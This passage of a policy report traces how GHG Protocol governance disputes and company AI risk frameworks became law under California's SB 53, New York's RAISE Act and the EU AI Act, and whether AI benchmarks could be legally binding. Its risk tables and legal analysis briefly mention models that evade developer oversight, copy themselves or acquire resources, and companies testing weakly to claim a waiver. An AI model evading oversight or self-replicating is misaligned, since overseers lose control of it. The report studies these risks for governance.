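The chair of the Steering Committee commissioned an independent review, and the reviewer presented his findings to the Board in April. The Protocol says he found "some process shortcomings" but "no material breach" of its rules. According to Cullenward, the reviewer had only 30 hours for the job and was not allowed to speak to the working group's scientists. The complainants received a five-page reply that they could not share even with other Board members. Without the full review, outsiders cannot tell whether its conclusion was fair.

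Cullenward resigned on 8 June. In August, *Dispute Over Counting Forest Carbon Roils Global Standard-Setter* (Raimonde, 2026) reported that Tim Searchinger, a Princeton researcher and WRI's technical director on land issues, had also resigned over the dispute. Searchinger told SourceMaterial that developments at the Protocol had undermined scientific integrity in both substance and process, and that he had been unable to correct them. If the test is whether the losing side stays, the Protocol's legitimacy among scientists has suffered. The industry-backed approach did have some scientific support, with 44 scientists signing a letter in favor, but a letter against it had 215 signatures.

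### The partnership with ISO

In September 2025 the Protocol and ISO agreed to merge their corporate standards and to write a new standard for product carbon footprints. The agreement should spare companies from following two sets of rules. Emmanuel Faber, the ISSB's chair, welcomed it, according to ESG Today's *ISO, GHG Protocol Unify Standards for Measuring and Reporting Emissions*.

For the product standard, the partners expanded an existing ISO group into a joint working group. Cullenward objects that the group's terms do not require the partners to disclose its members. The terms also use softer language about balance than those of the Protocol's ordinary groups. By April the Protocol had listed 23 members on its website, apparently its own nominees, but none appointed through ISO. Cullenward thinks the rules would allow a group of well over 100 members, with fewer than a fifth from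 academia or civil society.

The main corporate standard is in a better position. Its working groups publish their membership. GHG Protocol also added three ISO experts to each of four working groups, after the Board approved the change by nine votes to two.

Forest carbon could still come in through the product standard. According to Cullenward's letter, a WBCSD representative told the Board that the joint group's mandate covered the subject and that it might draw on existing ISO standards. SourceMaterial has seen ISO's method and reports that it closely matches the industry proposal. But the Board's April minutes record that the original agreement with ISO does not include the land standard, that some ISO rules conflict with that standard, and that the two organisations have begun exploratory talks with safeguards. The Protocol told SourceMaterial that it had not chosen an approach to forest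 carbon.

### What the Protocol has changed

The Protocol has met some of its critics' demands. It has published the rival forest proposals and the pilot results, and is taking comments on forest carbon until 1 February 2027. Cullenward sees the seven-month comment period as a delay that helps industry while the joint group works. In June the Steering Committee approved in principle a committee to oversee due process. How much this reassures critics will depend on who appoints the new committee's members and whether it can hear a complaint against the Steering Committee's chair.

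In October 2026 a coalition of civil society organisations published principles for the governance of corporate standards. *WRI welcomes new principles for good governance in corporate standards* (Wright, 2026) lists the coalition's demands: strong scientific foundations, transparent decisions, balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest. WRI (2026) welcomed the principles, which have no legal force. It can act on them because it co-hosts the Protocol, employs part of the secretariat and has a seat on the Steering Committee.

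### Who could enforce due process

The Protocol has a stronger duty to follow a fair procedure when the law relies on it. A public agency that changes a rule usually has to publish a draft, respond to comments and defend its decision in court. Under an undated reference, companies and the public can lose those protections unless the private body provides its own. WRI and WBCSD could fairly argue that legislators are responsible for the law and should check the standards they choose to rely on, but the Protocol should still follow its own rules, especially since it wants governments to use its standards. More procedure can also slow decisions, and the forest dispute has already lasted well over a year. Long consultations favour organisations that can pay staff to follow them.

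Few people could enforce such a duty directly. Since the Protocol is not a separate legal entity, a claimant would probably have to sue WRI or WBCSD and identify a legal right that the organisation had breached. The US constitutional guarantee of due process generally binds governments, not private organisations. ANSI requires balance and impartial appeals only from bodies it accredits, which do not include the Protocol.

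The most practical enforcers are the public authorities and standard-setters that decide whether to use the next edition. The ISSB and the European Commission can keep referring to the 2004 text until they are satisfied with how the Protocol produced the new one. California would have similar leverage if its Air Resources Board had to approve each edition. Any of them could announce conditions now, such as published membership, named votes and an independent appeal. Doing so before next year's consultation on the joint corporate standard would leave the Protocol time to comply.

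## How company AI risk frameworks became legal duties

WRI and WBCSD wrote one carbon standard for all companies, the Corporate Standard, and legislators decided how much of it to use. California and New York instead require each large AI developer to write, publish and follow its own risk framework. A small non-profit came up with the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and California put it into statute two years later, while the Corporate Standard took six years to influence its first major statute, Australia's act of 2007.

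### The proposal of 2023

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed responsible scaling policies when it was still called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as a developer's statement of what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue.

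For example, if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. If the developer couldn't stop misuse, it wouldn't let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would also stop developing further models with such abilities until its security improved.

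Under the proposal's escape clause, a developer could continue if its competitors' progress was creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and saw these policies as a testbed for later regulation, not a replacement for it. It also thought outsiders would probably want higher safety standards than developers set for themselves.

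Anthropic published the first such policy that same month, with four AI Safety Levels, according to AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar documents. No outside body could penalise a company for breaking its own policy.

### From Seoul to the EU code

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish risk frameworks. Each company would set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. The agreement retained METR's idea of a pause, but it was still voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it.

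The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, made some of this compulsory. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice sets out one way to do so. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, with about a thousand participants, and published it in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a framework and sends it to the Commission's AI Office. The company decides in advance which risks are acceptable and goes ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria.

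Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must show the Commission by other means that they comply with the act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the act. The code works much like Britain's guidance on carbon reporting, except that a regulator can question the content of a company's framework.

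### What California copied and what it cut

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

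According to its findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature chose frameworks because major developers had already made them "an industry best practice" but not all developers reported enough to protect the public. Carbon disclosure laws started in a similar way.

SB 53 never mentions METR, but most of the original proposal is recognisable in it:

| METR's component | What SB 53 requires of a large developer |
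|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds, which it chooses itself |
| Protections | Describe its safeguards and how it secures unreleased weights |
| Evaluation | Describe its risk assessments and its use of outside assessors |
| Response, including readiness to pause | Describe how it reviews risks before deployment and responds to incidents |
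| Accountability | Publish the framework, review it yearly, and justify material changes |

The act's main omission is that it doesn't require companies to promise to pause at a certain level of danger. A company that makes this promise in its framework has to keep it for as long as the promise remains there.

Legislators also dropped or weakened several of their own ideas. A later analysis for the California State Assembly says they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

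### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry had pressed for changes. Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it.

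The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no longer includes the ban and repeats California's finding about industry best practice almost word for word.

New York kept some stricter rules. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the developers' expense. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this office can also add reporting requirements by regulation.

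The path from voluntary policy to law now looks like this:

| Document | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies (from 2023) | The company | None | Voluntary, except where a law requires a framework |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Nobody | None | Voluntary |
| Safety chapter of the EU code (2025) | European Commission, under the AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Voluntary code; the Commission can fine breaches of the act |
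| SB 53 (2025) | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | New York's attorney general and the new office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum penalty is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

Hochul said the law created "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. As with the GHG Protocol, later adopters save effort by reusing an existing text. But the text that states are reusing is a public statute, and the private part is what each company writes to comply with it.

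### Which catastrophes count

METR gave two examples of dangerous capabilities in 2023: help with biological weapons, and an AI system's ability to acquire resources and copy itself without human help. Later documents kept these concerns and added others:

| Risk | EU code | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help |
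| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, if the model evades its developer or user |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation of people | Yes | No |
| Conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | No | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |

The state laws define a risk as catastrophic only if the model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition seems to exclude a $2 billion cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, but it covers the same attack if the model carries it out by itself. It also excludes many small frauds that add up to more than $1 billion, because they are not a single incident.

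Such a list works much like a carbon boundary, because companies must manage the risks on it and may ignore the rest. Discrimination and privacy are not on this list, though other laws cover them. The choice of risks supports Abdu and Jacobs's concern about the influence of AI specialists, because the law requires frameworks to address the dangers that developers and safety researchers were already studying.

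### Where the compute thresholds came from

The laws also need to define which models they cover. They do so mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

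6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above 10²⁵, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ threshold used in California and New York.

The computing thresholds in the California and EU laws did not come from company frameworks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was probably more than any existing model had used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California had already used the number in SB 1047 and kept it in SB 53. The EU settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023, when perhaps only GPT-4 and one or two other models exceeded it.

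Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and because the thresholds exempt most small firms without anyone having to test their models. Company policies gave compute a smaller role. In Anthropic's first policy, a fourfold increase in effective compute was a reason to test a model again, but the test results determined which safeguards the model needed.

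### How well compute identifies the riskiest models

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have needed far fewer three years later:

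36 months ÷ 8 = 4.5 halvings
10²⁶ ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations

A developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching either threshold. The estimate is uncertain, with a halving time anywhere from 5 to 14 months, but even the slowest rate implies a roughly sixfold drop.

DeepSeek's R1 was close to the best model available in January 2025, but its training compute was probably below the EU's threshold and far below California's. It rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several maths and coding tests. The Chinese company built R1 from its V3 model, which used about 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the extra training for R1 was small by comparison.

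The EU's threshold also covers more models than its drafters may have wanted. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵, including some that were no longer among the most capable. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that such a model poses no systemic risk. California's higher threshold covers fewer of these models but is more likely to miss a capable model trained efficiently.

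Training compute still works as a first filter, because the largest training runs usually produce the most capable models, and few companies can afford them. But it is a poor guide to risk when used alone. A small model trained on a larger model's outputs can gain much of the larger model's ability, and a model can also perform better if given more time on each answer. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other later training, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions.

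California added a revenue test, so only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need a framework. This spares smaller firms the paperwork, but revenue does not measure how dangerous a firm's models are. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

The thresholds are easier to update in the EU than in California. The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier draft of California's law would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered.

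### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a powerful model for its own research without releasing it. In California, this doesn't trigger the public report required when a model is released, because the act's definition of "deploy" covers only making a model available to others. The developer's framework must still address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

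The developer also sends summaries of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the new office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. Both states keep these summaries confidential. California's legislators removed a requirement to publish the assessments and wrote in the final act that disclosure could threaten public safety.

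The EU's duties apply to models that a provider places on the European market. Signatories to the code also agree to consider risks during development, but a model that a company never intends to sell or build into a product can fall outside the act.

This gap is becoming more important. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If the companies keep those models internal, the public will learn less about them than about released models, even though employees are more worried about the internal ones.

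### Public and international frameworks as a legal defence

Some laws give companies that follow a framework more legal protection if something goes wrong, but don't require companies to follow it.

In Texas, an AI law in force since January 2026 bans certain uses, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's risk framework for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. The reference to NIST's framework is undated, though NIST is a government agency rather than a private body. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI framework. If NIST made similar changes to the generative AI version, the standard for the Texas defence would change without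 a vote in Texas.

Colorado's 2024 act offered a similar defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Legislators delayed the act's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, so no company could ever use the defence. The replacement is a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027.

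These documents are awkward legal tests because they mostly describe how to manage risk and do not say how much is acceptable. The NIST framework sets out four activities (govern, map, measure and manage) but no pass mark. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers the company's management system and does not show that a particular model is safe.

The EU's harmonised standards would give stronger protection, because following one creates a presumption of conformity that authorities would have to overcome. European standards bodies are writing these standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Partly because the standards are late, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU code of practice does not give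 a presumption of conformity and only helps a company demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists.

### Whether the law fixes procedure and leaves the content free

SB 53 makes a company's own document binding on that company. In the terms used for carbon law, this is an undated reference to a text that the regulated company writes and may revise. The carbon equivalent would be California requiring each company to write its own accounting method and then comply with it. The usual objection to private lawmaking is weaker here because a developer sets rules only for itself, not for its competitors.

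Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, while another promises to withhold only models that would give an expert decisive help. Both frameworks can comply with SB 53, although the second allows much more dangerous models. If each developer releases a model that helps novices but not experts, only the first has broken its framework and faces a penalty. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer terms.

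SB 53 also lets a company change its promises without approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a third version of its policy, which dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards.

Companies are still not completely free to choose what their frameworks say. A framework must cover ten topics, including internal use and the security of model weights, so a company cannot leave out an inconvenient one. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Publication lets researchers and journalists compare frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must publicly explain why.

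The defence of this approach is that nobody yet knows what the content should be. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late could leave people unprotected. They support what they call "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. That is a reasonable way to learn, provided the checking takes place. California removed independent audits from the bill, so the state depends heavily on company disclosures and on whistleblowers, whom the act protects from retaliation.

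"Procedure without content" therefore describes California and New York fairly well, and the EU less well. The EU code lists risks that every signatory must assess, and the Commission can ask whether a company's safeguards are adequate under the act. But the company still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

### Federal proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force. The leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. As of 2 December, VandeHei and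 Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement.

A draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices leaked in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who called the bill a translation of Anthropic's own policy proposals into legislative language. This route was much shorter than the one the carbon rules took, because Anthropic drafted the legal text itself, without an outside standard-setter.

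In SB 53, a transparency law, California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion help define which risks a company must manage. The draft used them to limit the government's power to intervene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above those levels. The draft would also have overridden some state laws and allowed developers to pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

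Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

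On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). It calls for legislation that combines risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. The government could also block training or releases. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If the law itself fixed this waiting period, a company could not remove it by revising its framework.

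David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The economics are sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05 per cent of a company's revenue of $10 billion, but 25 per cent of a revenue of $20 million.

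Whether the argument applies depends on whom a law covers. A start-up with $20 million in revenue doesn't need a framework in California or New York, and a business that only fine-tunes someone else's model would rarely use enough compute to count as a frontier developer. A federal law with similar thresholds would avoid most of the problem Sacks describes. But safety advocates point out that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them, so an exemption that protects competition also leaves some risks uncovered.

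Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, makes the broader charge that big business does not need to capture these rules because it created them. This is partly true of risk frameworks, which companies were using before any state required them. But the changes to SB 53 do not fit the theory that large developers wanted rules to burden their rivals. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million exempted more of the smaller competitors, and cutting audits and penalties made the law easier on everyone it covered. In California, the evidence is stronger that industry pressure weakened the rules.

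Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). To enact one, Democrats would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

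## Whether AI evaluation suites could be written into law

Every AI risk framework depends on tests, because a developer that promises to withhold a dangerous model has to find out whether the model is dangerous. California and New York let developers choose the tests. A stricter law could name any of four things:

- a test set, which is a fixed collection of questions or tasks
- a score threshold, which is the result at which a duty begins or ends
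- a testing procedure, which is a set of rules for running and reporting tests
- an approved evaluator, which is a person or body whose tests count

A driving licence involves all four, since the state has a bank of theory questions, a pass mark, rules for the road test and licensed examiners. AI law is much less complete, and the nearest provisions are all in the EU:

| Target | Closest legal provision | Does it bind today? |
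|---|---|---|
| Test set | AI Act, Article 51, which mentions benchmarks | No, because it names none |
| Score threshold | The EU code's comparison with a "safe reference model" | Only through a voluntary code |
| Testing procedure | AI Act, Article 55, which requires "standardised protocols" | Yes, but the act doesn't say which protocols |
| Approved evaluator | AI Act, Article 92, and a regulation of July 2026 | Yes, when the Commission decides to test a model |

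### Test sets that a law could name

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators may assess with benchmarks. The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act, so it could write a test set into EU law without new legislation. The text in force in July 2026 named no benchmarks. Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, such benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk, which is a demanding condition. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability tests to identify risky models.

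AILuminate is an obvious candidate. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, released it in December 2024. It has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Half the prompts are public, so that developers can practise, and half are hidden. Other AI models classify the answers as safe or unsafe, and a model's grade depends mainly on how its share of unsafe answers compares with a reference system's. If the reference system gave unsafe answers 2 per cent of the time, a model would need a rate between 1 and 3 per cent for a grade of "Good" and below 1 per cent for "Very Good".

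The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention AILuminate. If a law required an AILuminate grade of "Good" without specifying the edition of the benchmark, MLCommons could change companies' duties by choosing a safer reference system, much as WRI and WBCSD can change duties under SB 253 by revising the GHG Protocol.

American agencies are building test sets too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test from the data company Scale AI that should help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. CAISSI is the latest name for the Commerce Department centre known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has also started a programme that grades models on data it keeps private.

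Neither test is compulsory, but such tests could have commercial force without a statute if they decided which models government agencies can buy. NIST reports that the centre has agreed to support AI evaluation when the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, buys AI for federal use.

### A relative score in the EU code

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the nearest thing to a legal pass mark. It requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate a model, but waives this if the model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other reason to think it riskier than the reference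 model.

The reference can be an earlier model that has been through the full risk assessment, or one that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The waiver will therefore rarely apply to a company's most capable new model, which will normally score higher than its predecessors. It is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions.

Companies benefit from a low score here, so they have a reason not to test too hard. To prevent this, the code requires testers to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full ability. But companies can choose any benchmarks that are relevant and up to date, so two companies could claim the same waiver on different evidence.

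### Binding rules on procedure

The act's main testing duty, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This duty has applied since August 2025, and companies can now be fined for breaching it. But nobody has finished writing a harmonised standard that specifies the protocols.

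For now the code fills the gap. It requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate within the test itself) and external validity (the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere), and to be reproducible by other researchers. It gives testers access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

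CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that following the code gives companies a presumption of conformity, but the second paragraph of *Article 55* reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. The mistake could discourage companies from trying another method if their advisers treat the code as a safe harbour.

The American equivalent is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft guide to choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A companion NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, covers the statistics.

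### Evaluators with legal powers

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can test a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or when the company has not provided enough information to judge compliance. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and the company has to provide access or face a fine.

Detailed rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as a company's employees have, including to the model's weights. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the testers did. The company can object that an expert is not independent, but it cannot veto the appointment.

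When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It may also keep a standing list of experts and appoint from it without a new selection process. That list would be close to a register of approved evaluators, although companies could still hire others for their own tests.

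### Borrowed authority

Abdu and Jacobs object that AI evaluations carry the authority of standards without the consensus behind it. They add that people in other industries first agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it. With AI, the test often comes first and takes the place of the missing standard. For example, a model can pass a "fairness" test even though no group with a stake in the matter has agreed on what fair treatment requires.

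There are also many competing tests and little agreement on which suits which purpose, so a company can choose the ones on which its model scores well. Abdu and Jacobs add that talk of standards can delay regulation. They cite Senate testimony in which Anthropic's chief executive compared AI with cars and aircraft, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for more funding for measurement. In their reading, this puts technical experts from industry at the centre of decisions about whether to regulate.

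That reading is somewhat unfair, because the science was immature and a law that relied on bad tests would have done harm. Their point about sequence is stronger. As with the GHG Protocol, a legislator who writes a finished benchmark into law also adopts its author's choices, here about what counts as harm.

They do not think making tests look more like standards would be enough. They want policymakers to first settle the goals with experts in the relevant harms and the people affected, and to give the public interest a place in the process. Formal standard-setting has not always met this ideal either. Abdu and Jacobs note that from about the 1980s, small groups of private firms began to write standards faster by leaving other interests out.

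### Attempts to build consensus

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a permanent EU body to build consensus on AI evaluation. Its members would come from universities, civil society, auditing firms and government. They would write standards for AI evaluations, update them about every 12 months, vet outside evaluators, and audit the evaluations' methods and results.

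The proposal's four criteria for a good evaluation were internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. An evaluation is portable if different organisations can run it on their own equipment without much extra work.

Paskov and colleagues acknowledged that the taskforce might fail to match industry salaries or move too slowly to keep up with the technology. Its paperwork might discourage new evaluators when good ones were already scarce. Its standards might give a false sense of security, because it would be hard to tell whether they were making anyone safer.

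The EU adopted parts of this plan without creating the taskforce. The 2025 code requires three of the four criteria and omits portability. A scientific panel advises the AI Office, and under the European Commission's rules its experts should be paid and independent of AI companies. The Signatory Taskforce that now exists is nearly the opposite of what Paskov and colleagues wanted. Its members are companies that signed the code, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*. The AI Office chairs it, and it can comment on official guidance.

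Governments have made progress on evaluation methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces a list of practices that public bodies from several countries agree on, along with questions they have not settled. The list is good evidence that specialists can agree on how to run a test.

The EU's approach doesn't answer the objection about what to test and who decides. In June 2026 the AI Office looked for experts to help it write independence and qualification requirements for outside evaluators. The selection criteria in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) were experience in evaluating AI models or a record in AI governance, and did not include expertise in a particular harm, such as disease outbreaks or discrimination. The EU's code of practice is better on this point, since it requires evaluation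 teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing.

### Whether tests measure what they claim

A test has construct validity if its score reflects the quality it claims to measure. In the largest recent review of construct validity, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests when comparing models, so most could not show whether a difference in scores was more than chance. About a quarter relied at least partly on material chosen for convenience, such as questions from existing exams.

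Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on such questions may still fail at the same kind of problem with larger numbers, so its score can overstate how well it does mathematics in general.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, reached similar conclusions. It reviewed about 100 studies that criticised benchmarks and found recurring problems with construct validity, commercial incentives and developers tuning models to the test. Because these studies were all critical, the review is better evidence of what kinds of problems exist than of how common they are. Bean and colleagues' sample is more representative, but it covers published academic benchmarks, not the private tests that companies use for their most serious decisions.

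Paskov and colleagues point to Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, which checked whether the model would comply with harmful requests. The tests did not cover versions with the safeguards removed, although anyone could download the model and cheaply remove them through further training. The results might have been accurate for the version Meta tested, but they were a poor guide to the danger of releasing the model.

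A single average can also hide unreliable behaviour. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers drew NIST's attention to their work on the reliability of AI agents. They had examined 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than average ability. The difference is easy to see with a simple calculation. If an agent completes a task correctly 90 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds five times in a row is:

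0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent

A law on AI in hospitals would probably need the second figure more than the first. Tests are still useful, since a regulator without them would have to rely on companies' descriptions of their own models. But judging by the published evidence, few existing benchmarks meet the EU's "strong predictors" condition.

### How quickly a score goes out of date

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as design and data work, at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, more than 16 times the best score 13 months earlier.

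Suppose that in late 2025 a legislature had required a special licence for any model scoring above 10 per cent. That limit was four times the best score at the time and would have looked distant. Anthropic's table also gave about 21 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so at least three models were above the limit by November 2026. The yearly review that Paskov and colleagues suggested would have come just as the limit stopped separating the leading models.

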